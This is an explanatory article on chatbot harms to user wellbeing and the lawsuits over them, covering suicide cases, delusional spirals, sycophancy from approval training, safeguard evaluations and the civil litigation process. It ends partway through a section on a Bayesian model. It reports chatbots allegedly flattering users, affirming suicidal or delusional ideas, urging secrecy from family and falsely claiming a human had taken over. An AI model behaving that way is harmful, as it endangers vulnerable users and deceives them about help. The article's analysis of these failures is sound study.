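# Harms from AI chatbots to user wellbeing and the liability claims they generate

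## Chatbots, their users and the basics of an injury claim

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. People use chatbots to look things up, write and do schoolwork, and many also talk to them about their feelings. Some users have died by suicide, lost touch with reality or become dependent on the chatbot after long conversations about their feelings. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, filed the first lawsuit against a chatbot company over a user's death. The user was her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. By May 2026 more than two dozen suits had followed against OpenAI and other makers, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times report reprinted in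 The Star.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The input at each step is the whole conversation so far (up to a length limit), along with instructions from the company that the user does not see. Companies add search tools and safety filters around this loop, but nothing in the loop itself checks a sentence against the facts. The user's own words also affect the reply. If someone has written for an hour on the premise that the neighbours are spying on them, a reply that accepts that premise is fairly likely.

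After this first training, a model has no consistent style and may answer a question with a list of further questions. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it on human approval. People read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. It estimates the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so a reply that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The engineers then adjust the chatbot until its replies get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

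The score measures approval. People mostly approve of replies that are accurate and useful, and training makes such replies more common. But people also like to hear that they are right, and if that preference decides even a modest share of the comparisons, training makes agreement more common too. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. It can arise even if nobody at the company wants it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model at the centre of most of the suits against the company, was known for it.

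A model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Persistent memory is separate software that saves notes about the user, or passages from old conversations, and adds them to the input of new ones. It lets a chatbot ask on Thursday about the exam a student dreaded on Monday, but it can also make a mistaken idea outlast the conversation in which it began. Companies advertise the feature. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement, promotes the company's new assistants as ones that "learn what matters to you".

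Developers also give chatbots a human-like style, with a name, a voice, the word "I", expressions of concern, and closing questions that invite another message. A user may know that a chatbot is a program and still respond to it as company. Memory strengthens this effect because users find it easier to confide in a chatbot when they don't have to explain their troubles again each time.

### General assistants, companion chatbots and who uses them

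A general assistant is a chatbot for any task, while a companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or role-play. Michael Robb, who has studied the subject for the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, describes two typical companion services. On Character.AI, users create or talk to personas, including celebrities and anime figures. Replika offers a personal "friend" or "partner" whose appearance and personality the user chooses. It remembers conversations, and Robb describes it as designed to encourage emotional attachment. The definition includes use as well as design because a person can treat a general assistant as a companion, and many of the lawsuits concern ChatGPT.

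General assistants have enormous audiences. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December, up from more than 900 million in February, according to company figures cited in Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* puts Gemini at 950 million monthly users in mid-2026, though a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, based on data that exclude anyone under 18.

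The available figures on companion chatbot use come from surveys, mostly of young people, and they are inconsistent. The highest comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teenagers said they had tried a companion at least once and over half said they used one at least a few times a month. The questionnaire told respondents not to count homework helpers or voice assistants that only answer questions. But *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, found that only 64% used chatbots of any kind. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the share of teenagers who have used one cannot exceed the share who have used any chatbot. Differences in sampling may explain some of the gap, but some teenagers probably counted ordinary conversations with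 ChatGPT as companionship.

Figures for a single service are much lower. *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025) cites a national poll in which 59% of US teenagers used ChatGPT and 14% of those from lower- and middle-income homes used Character.AI. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025, so its teenage audience has presumably shrunk since. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, including the United States. A third of them used AI as a companion. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too.

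Estimates of how many teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support depend a good deal on the question asked. McClain and colleagues found that 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children in March 2026, found that 39% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 48% of those aged 16 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. About nine in ten teenagers at those ages use AI, so the figures are roughly 35% and 44% of everyone in the two groups. The question was worded more loosely than in the earlier survey and covered all kinds of AI tools.

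Some of the difference may also reflect growth in use. In the surveys behind ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support*, the share of young people who had used a chatbot for that purpose rose from 13% to 19.1% in a year. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), an NPR report, gives a still higher figure, with nearly two-thirds using chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. The figure comes from 5,500 pupils at schools already enrolled with The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, so it is not nationally representative.

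At least one in eight US teenagers, and perhaps as many as four in ten, have probably turned to an AI system about an emotional matter at some time. But only 5% of the children surveyed by Common Sense Media said they would go to a chatbot first about their feelings, compared with 56% who chose a trusted adult and 32% who chose a friend. One in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the rate for that age group at twice as high.

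### What counts as a wellbeing harm

A wellbeing harm is an injury to a user's mental health, relationships or life that is connected with chatbot conversations. The definition uses "connected with" rather than the stronger "caused by" because the two sides usually dispute the cause. It identifies injuries worth investigating without settling who, if anyone, should pay for them.

A man who already has bipolar disorder might stop sleeping, write to a chatbot through several nights and end up in hospital. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson calls cause and effect in such cases a "chicken-or-egg question" and expects companies to argue that the excessive use was a symptom of the illness. Even if that is true of this man, his case falls within the definition, because the conversations were part of the episode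 and may have made it longer or worse. Earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim in US law. A defendant can be liable for making a vulnerable person's condition worse, but not for the illness that person would have had anyway.

Wrong medical answers are at the other edge of this subject. Someone who asks a chatbot once about a rash, follows bad advice and is left with a scar was harmed by wrong information, much as a reader could be by a misprint in a medical handbook. The injury has little to do with the back-and-forth of a conversation. Such errors still matter, because by early 2026 some 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health and wellness questions.

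The death of Sam Nelson, a California student, in May 2025 is harder to classify. According to The Star, ChatGPT at first declined to answer Nelson's questions about using drugs and advised seeing a medical professional, but over the following months it began to give detailed and at times encouraging guidance. Nelson's mother and her husband sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that the content of ChatGPT's answers amounted to the unauthorised practice of medicine, and that its sycophantic design led it to endorse a user's bad ideas. OpenAI replied that the exchanges took place on an earlier version, since withdrawn, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. On the facts alleged, the death counts as a wellbeing harm because the plaintiffs trace it to a change in the chatbot's conduct over many months, rather than to a single mistaken answer, which would not be enough.

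People disagree about whether injuries like these belong at the centre of AI safety. Under the wellbeing framing, safety means protecting individual users from harm connected with their conversations. Under the catastrophic framing, it means preventing rare events with mass casualties or very large losses. Under the compliance framing, it means meeting stated legal duties, such as notices, protocols, age checks and reports.

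### A civil claim from complaint to verdict

The lawsuits are civil cases, in which one party seeks money or a court order from another. A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff gives their account of the facts, the legal grounds for the claim and what they want. The plaintiff may be the injured user, the family of someone who has died or a state government. Nelson's parents want damages and a pause in the operation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for personalised health advice. Lawyers must have a reasonable basis for what they plead, but they don't have to prove it yet, and they choose which lines of a conversation to quote. A complaint is therefore only weak evidence of what happened, although it is good evidence of what a family believes.

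The defendant can then ask the judge to end the case early by filing a motion to dismiss or, in California state court, a demurrer. To rule on it, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its backer Google reached this stage in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed the claims for product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment to proceed, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

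In that ruling, Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which left the question open for later. There had been no trial, and she had made no finding about why Setzer died, although Psychiatric Times says she ruled against the company on the speech question in "the initial phase of the trial".

If the case survives, the defendant files an answer that admits or denies each allegation and raises defences. In the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI denied that its technology had caused the death and argued that the law of defective products did not apply because ChatGPT was a service. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and have its witnesses answer questions under oath. In these cases, the documents can include full chat logs, internal test results and staff emails. Experts examine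 the medical history and give opinions on diagnosis and cause. A document from discovery carries more weight than an allegation because anyone with access can check it, although courts often keep these documents confidential and a single email can mislead out of context. After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury.

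At trial, the plaintiff bears most of the burden of proof. The standard is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A plaintiff who alleges negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused an actual injury. In strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. The company must prove any defences it raises, such as that the user was partly at fault. Some remedies require stronger proof. In California, for example, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

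Most civil cases never get that far because the parties settle, as they did in Garcia's case. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim, usually for money and usually with no admission of fault. An outsider can infer that both sides preferred the terms to the risk and expense of continuing, but a company may settle to avoid publicity or discovery as well as to avoid losing. A lawsuit can still lead to product changes without any court finding. Character.AI changed its safety practices and barred minors from open-ended chat after Garcia sued.

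A verdict carries more weight than an allegation or a settlement because jurors reach it after both sides have tested the evidence. But it settles the facts only for those parties, the judge can reduce the award, and an appeal court can overturn the judgment. Two verdicts from March 2026 often come up in discussions of chatbot liability, though both were about social media and neither jury had to decide whether a chatbot had injured anyone. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google over the addictive design of Instagram and YouTube, and a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating state consumer protection law. Psychiatric Times nevertheless counts both as victories over "Big AI".

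## Suicide and self-harm in conversations with chatbots

Suicide seldom has a single cause, and most people who think about it never attempt it. Many of them now mention it to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach a crisis counsellor.)

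A chatbot can fail such a user in four ways. It can miss the danger, or detect it without anyone stepping in. It can give information that makes an attempt more dangerous. It can encourage suicide or make death sound attractive. It can discourage the user from telling anyone else. A filter that blocks practical information would help with the second failure but do little about the last two, because a warm reply with no such information can still push someone towards death or away from their family. Most of the reported cases involve several of these failures.

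### Missed warnings and dangerous information

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and died in February 2024. Many of his conversations were romantic or sexual role-play with a persona based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges in her complaint that he grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. His parents arranged therapy, and a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. But Setzer preferred to talk to the persona about his problems, according to Kevin Roose's New York Times report *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024).

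The persona responded inconsistently when Setzer wrote about suicide. In one exchange that Roose quotes, it told him not to talk like that. In another, which Garcia quotes in the complaint, it asked whether he had a plan and then dismissed his doubts about it. The last messages continued the love story, and Garcia reads them as encouragement. The persona stayed in character even when it discouraged him, and Character.AI had no pop-up at the time directing users to a crisis line.

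Character.AI expressed its condolences and said it had since added such a pop-up. It also told CBS News that the user had rewritten some of the persona's replies to make them sexually explicit, so a log from the service doesn't always show what the model produced. In court, the company relied mainly on free speech as a defense, and the case settled before any ruling on the cause of Setzer's death. The company and Garcia's lawyers then issued a joint statement crediting Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*).

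Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents' main allegation is that ChatGPT told him about suicide methods, including the one he used (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They date the first such discussion to January 2025. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, also alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as "the only confidant who understood Adam". When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden.

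In the chat logs, the parents counted 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's own monitoring software classed 377 messages as self-harm content. According to the complaint, the software gave 23 of those messages a confidence score above 90%, and flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are right, the software detected the danger but the company had no effective way to act on it.

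In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI describes the same conversations differently. It says ChatGPT refused to respond to many of Raine's queries about self-harm and directed him to loved ones, crisis lines and other help "more than 100 times". It also cites Raine's messages about having had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and concludes that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). The Guardian reported that OpenAI also blamed Raine's "misuse" of the system (Booth, 2025). Whether a user's own act ends the company's legal responsibility is a separate question.

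The two sets of numbers are compatible. A reply that refers someone to a suicide crisis line presumably mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions probably come from the referrals, which makes the larger number less damning than it looks. But a hundred referrals don't make up for a single reply with dangerous information, and a referral does little good if the next message goes back to planning. The order and wording of the messages matter more than the totals. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's interpretation against them.

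Monitoring allegedly failed at an earlier point in the case of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died in 2025. Her mother alleges that Carrier told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged the conversations for human review. ChatGPT did suggest a crisis line, but when Carrier replied that crisis lines were no use, it allegedly agreed with her, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026), a Reuters report. Such sycophancy is especially dangerous in this setting because suicidal people often feel hopeless about getting help. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Carrier used was no longer available.

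### Isolation and the romanticising of death

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had recently finished a master's degree in Texas, died in July 2025. He had used ChatGPT since late 2023, at first for homework. His parents sued in Los Angeles that November, alleging that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged him to withdraw from his family. In one exchange they quote, he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, and ChatGPT told him he didn't owe anyone his presence because of a date on the calendar.

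A friend might give similar advice to someone with a cruel parent, but Shamblin's parents describe a close family from which their son was withdrawing, and the advice supported that withdrawal. A chatbot receives only the user's account of a family quarrel, and its training rewards it for taking the user's side. It can therefore isolate a user even if nobody designed it to, although the parents allege that the company's deliberate choices led to this result.

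CNN journalists read nearly 70 pages of messages from Shamblin's last night, so this case is better documented publicly than most. The conversation lasted more than four and a half hours. He made his intention clear, and the chatbot mostly responded with affirmation, giving him a crisis line number only near the end. It also told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said it could not. The false message was a separate failure, because a person who believes that help is coming has less reason to look for it. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

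A chatbot can also help users hide suicidal thoughts, even if it doesn't discourage them from telling others. In the New York Times essay *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Laura Reiley writes about her daughter Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29. ChatGPT gave Rottenberg mostly sensible advice and told her to seek professional help. But she could also talk to it about suicide without her parents or her therapist finding out. Reiley did not sue, and she does not blame the chatbot for the death. She objects that it could not alert anyone, whereas a human therapist in the same position might have had a duty to act.

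The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon who died in April 2026, mainly alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death. They sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists their complaint among 13 against the company from two days that month. Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The family alleges that from January 2026 the conversations turned to the meaning of life and to philosophers such as Nietzsche, Camus and Schopenhauer, and that the chatbot presented suicide approvingly. According to the Egyptian newspaper Youm7's account of the complaint, *تفاصيل دعوى ضد OpenAI* (2026), he asked ChatGPT outright on 30 March whether he should end his life, and about six minutes later it replied with a phrase about freedom. On the day he died, it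 allegedly agreed to a request that should have made his intention obvious.

His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, describe him as a healthy boy at the top of his class with no history of mental illness. They say the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is accurate, the company will find it harder to point to an earlier illness than it did in Raine's case. The account doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his death, since families and investigators often miss signs of depression in teenagers.

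Two of the family's other points are weaker. The lawyers say that ChatGPT led Habib into philosophy "unprompted", but Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that, according to the suit, the shift came after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, so discussing Stoicism would have been a natural response. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib's father also says that the words "eudaimonia" (Greek for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, but those are standard terms in ancient ethics and have nothing to do with death. The exchange of 30 March is far stronger evidence, if the logs confirm it, because a discussion of philosophy does not excuse an approving answer to a child who asks whether to die.

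OpenAI has also used the defence that ChatGPT is a service in the coordinated cases that Habib's family joined, but that defence does not settle what the chatbot told him. The dates of his conversations are awkward for the company because they took place months after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model and after OpenAI had promised better protection for users in crisis. In Carrier's case, OpenAI could point out that the version she used was no longer available.

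Other families have made similar allegations. Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits in November 2025, four of which concerned deaths by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The four who died were Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joe Ceccanti, 48. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued Character.AI over her 2023 death, and Calvert expected their case to settle, along with Garcia's and others.

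### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, a chatbot correctly points to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company promised to strengthen protection in long conversations, as Fortune also reported.

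OpenAI did not explain the weakening in detail, but several features of language models may account for it. Engineers do much of their safety training on short exchanges, so a conversation of several hundred messages is less like what the model has learned to handle. The model also tends to continue a conversation in the same manner, so after two hours as a loyal friend who never argues, it is unlikely to object suddenly. One bad reply makes another more likely because the first becomes part of the model's input. In a very long conversation, the software may also drop the oldest messages, which can include the one in which the user first talked about suicide.

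Monitoring software that scores each message separately has a related difficulty. "I've decided", "thank you for everything" and a question about posting photographs all look harmless alone, but any of them would alarm a reader who knew what the user had written the night before. Scoring whole conversations instead costs more and raises more false alarms, each of which may lead to a stranger reading someone's private messages.

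Long use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose that each reply to a suicidal user has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, whatever came before it. Over 300 replies, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A low failure rate in tests of single messages therefore offers poor protection to someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months. It is also hard to identify why a particular failure happened, since a bad reply late in a long conversation could result from weakened safeguards or from the number of replies. OpenAI's statement was about the length of a single conversation, whereas Setzer, Raine and Habib used their chatbots over many separate conversations. Persistent memory can carry a gloomy theme or an affectionate manner from one conversation to the next, so the problems of long conversations and repeated use overlap.

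One possible safeguard is to end the conversation as soon as a user mentions suicide. The Raines allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm, and that in May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the company told it not to quit such conversations. They present the change as the removal of a safeguard. Carrier's mother wants a court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically.

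There is a serious argument for letting chatbots talk about suicide, because a flat refusal can leave a frightened person alone at the worst moment. Crisis counsellors learn to ask about suicide directly and keep listening, but they can also recognise when talking isn't enough and bring in someone else. A chatbot that imitates the listening but can't get help does only part of what a counsellor does. In September 2025, OpenAI partly addressed this by introducing parental controls that can alert a parent to signs of acute distress. These protect only teenagers whose parents have linked an account, not adults like Shamblin and Carrier.

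### Tests of replies to suicidal users

Researchers can test some of this by experiment. One of the best-known early experiments is *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, and colleagues. They wrote 30 questions about suicide, from requests for statistics to requests for dangerous information. Thirteen clinicians rated each question on a five-level scale according to how far a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, collecting 9,000 replies.

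None of the three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, directly answered any question at the highest level of risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest level. At the second-highest level, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also declined to answer many harmless questions, including some from people who may have wanted facts to help a friend. The researchers concluded that the chatbots didn't distinguish between the intermediate levels of risk as the clinicians did.

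The study is now mainly of historical interest. The companies have replaced all three models several times, and the researchers recorded whether a chatbot answered, which is only part of answering well. More importantly, they asked each question on its own, so a chatbot could have passed every item and still have failed Raine or Shamblin, whose conversations had gone on for hours or months.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published results for longer exchanges in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025). The company tested its models in three settings. In the first, the model received a single message with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In the second, the risk developed gradually over several turns of a simulated conversation. In the third, the new model took over partway through real conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which older models had often responded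 badly.

| Share of appropriate responses | Single message | Simulated conversation | Continuing an older conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 98.6% | 86% | 70% |

The two models score almost equally on single messages, and by that measure alone the problem was nearly solved in August. The other two columns show a large difference between the models, and even the better one still fails in many cases. The scores also suggest that it is hard for a model to change course once its earlier replies have gone wrong. However, Anthropic chose difficult cases for the longer tests, so some of the drop from left to right comes from harder material rather than length.

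OpenAI reported more favourable figures for ChatGPT in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that the model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. That higher figure is surprising given what the company had said in August, but the two tests used different material, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI disclosed that the clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Because they disagreed this often about what a good reply is, a score above 90% means that the model usually followed the company's own rules, which other experts might dispute.

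Both companies wrote and graded their own tests, and both have released newer models since. Outside tests of models from late 2025 had less reassuring results. Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab posed as teenagers in conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that the chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide fairly well but missed hints scattered across a longer conversation. Companion chatbots seem to be worse. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared 25 chatbots using simulated teenagers in crisis, some of them suicidal. The general assistants responded appropriately more than four-fifths of the time, and the companions about a fifth of the time.

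### Users who credit a chatbot with keeping them alive

Some users report the opposite effect. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for at least a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide or acting on such thoughts. This is plausible because suicidal crises often pass within hours, and a chatbot is available at any hour, costs little and doesn't make the user fear being judged or sent to hospital. Even the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT sometimes gave the right advice.

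However, the survey is weak evidence that Replika prevents suicide. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 30 would have recovered anyway or after talking to a friend. It probably missed people who found the chatbot upsetting and stopped using it before the month was up, and it could not include anyone who had died. The students were also using Replika several years ago, when it ran on much simpler models. The survey does show that some people sincerely believe a chatbot helped them through a crisis, and a rule that ended every conversation about suicide would take that help away from them. A randomised trial could compare a chatbot that continues the conversation with one that quickly hands the user over to a person, provided that human counsellors monitored both groups closely.

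## Delusional beliefs that grow in long conversations

Long conversations with a chatbot can also change what people believe. Some users have become convinced that they had made a great scientific discovery. Others have come to believe that the chatbot was alive and loved them. The press calls this "AI psychosis", a term that conflates several conditions.

### Delusion, psychosis and mania

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (DSM-5-TR) defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's classification (ICD-11) adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture, which excludes ordinary religious faith. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong claim about tax law, but drops it once an accountant explains the mistake, does not have a delusion. People with grandiose delusions believe they have special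 powers or importance, and people with persecutory delusions believe that others are plotting against them.

Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that aren't there) and speech too disorganised to follow. Mania is a disturbance of mood and energy that lasts a week or more. A manic person feels unusually elated or irritable, needs little sleep, thinks and talks fast and takes risks. Severe mania can include delusions, often grandiose ones, but many manic people never become psychotic.

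"AI psychosis" appears in neither diagnostic manual. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the term to the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard, who asked in 2023 whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, but newspapers made it popular in 2025. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compared the reported cases with the symptoms in both manuals and found that the label fits poorly. Most cases involve delusions, but hallucinations are rare and disorganised speech is not prominent. People also use the label for mania without psychotic symptoms and for emotional dependence. The label implies that the AI caused the illness, which nobody has established.

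Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that an official diagnosis might lead more doctors to ask new patients about chatbots and could let health authorities count cases. But existing diagnoses, such as acute and transient psychotic disorder, already cover many of these episodes, with chatbot use as a contributing circumstance. Doctors can also ask about chatbots without a new diagnosis, so the case for waiting seems stronger. A more neutral term for what happens in the conversation itself is "delusional spiral", a long exchange in which the user and chatbot reinforce a false belief step by step.

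### A new illness, an old illness or a new theme

A chatbot might trigger an illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness the person already had. Or it might supply only the theme of a delusion, so that a man who would have believed the television was sending him messages believes ChatGPT is sending them instead. The difference matters in court because a company does not have to pay for an illness the person would have had anyway.

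In a lawsuit against OpenAI, a California man with bipolar disorder alleges that he told ChatGPT about his delusions and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

Jacob Irwin's case looks more like a new illness. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Irwin, a 30-year-old from Wisconsin who is on the autism spectrum, had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness. He had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. It praised the theory, and when he wondered whether he was unwell, it told him he was fine. He went into hospital with mania in May 2025. Irwin sued OpenAI that November, in one of seven suits that two legal groups filed together, and alleges that ChatGPT caused the episode. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood,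 so the lack of an earlier diagnosis doesn't show that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

Irwin's mother later asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong, and it replied that it had failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic episode. This reply, which made headlines as an admission, is poor evidence because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree when the user accuses it.

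*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of such accounts, analysed 185 reports that affected users, relatives and friends had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 of them. They suspected a new illness in 44.9% of all the reports and a worsening of an old one in 11.4%. But they often disagreed about which illnesses were new, with an agreement score of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More than half of the people writing about themselves mentioned an earlier diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about one. Some of the apparently new illnesses were therefore probably old ones that the writer didn't know about or didn't mention.

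### How the loop works

A spiral can start when a user mentions a tentative idea. The chatbot affirms it and usually adds something, such as a grander name or a next step. The user becomes more confident and states the idea more firmly or asks where it leads. The chatbot's next reply then goes further, partly because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In a private chat, nobody else is there to object, laugh or change the subject, as friends might.

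Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, developed delusional beliefs while talking with ChatGPT in May 2025. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times obtained the full transcript. Brooks began with a question about the number pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours, ChatGPT persuaded him that the two of them had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he wrote to government agencies to warn them. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

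Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him it was very unlikely to be true. Gemini's advantage was a fresh conversation, without hundreds of earlier replies praising the idea, rather than any special mathematical insight. Brooks then gave up the belief, so it may never have been a delusion in the strict psychiatric sense, although it had taken over his life for three weeks. He too sued OpenAI in November 2025.

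### A model with a perfectly rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether only careless or unwell people can fall into a delusional spiral. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who revises their confidence exactly as the rules of probability require.

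The user wants to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and starts out 50% confident in each. Every round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states one of the answers. A user who is 70% confident in an answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
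3. With probability s, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's statement, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial, updates their confidence.

The update follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

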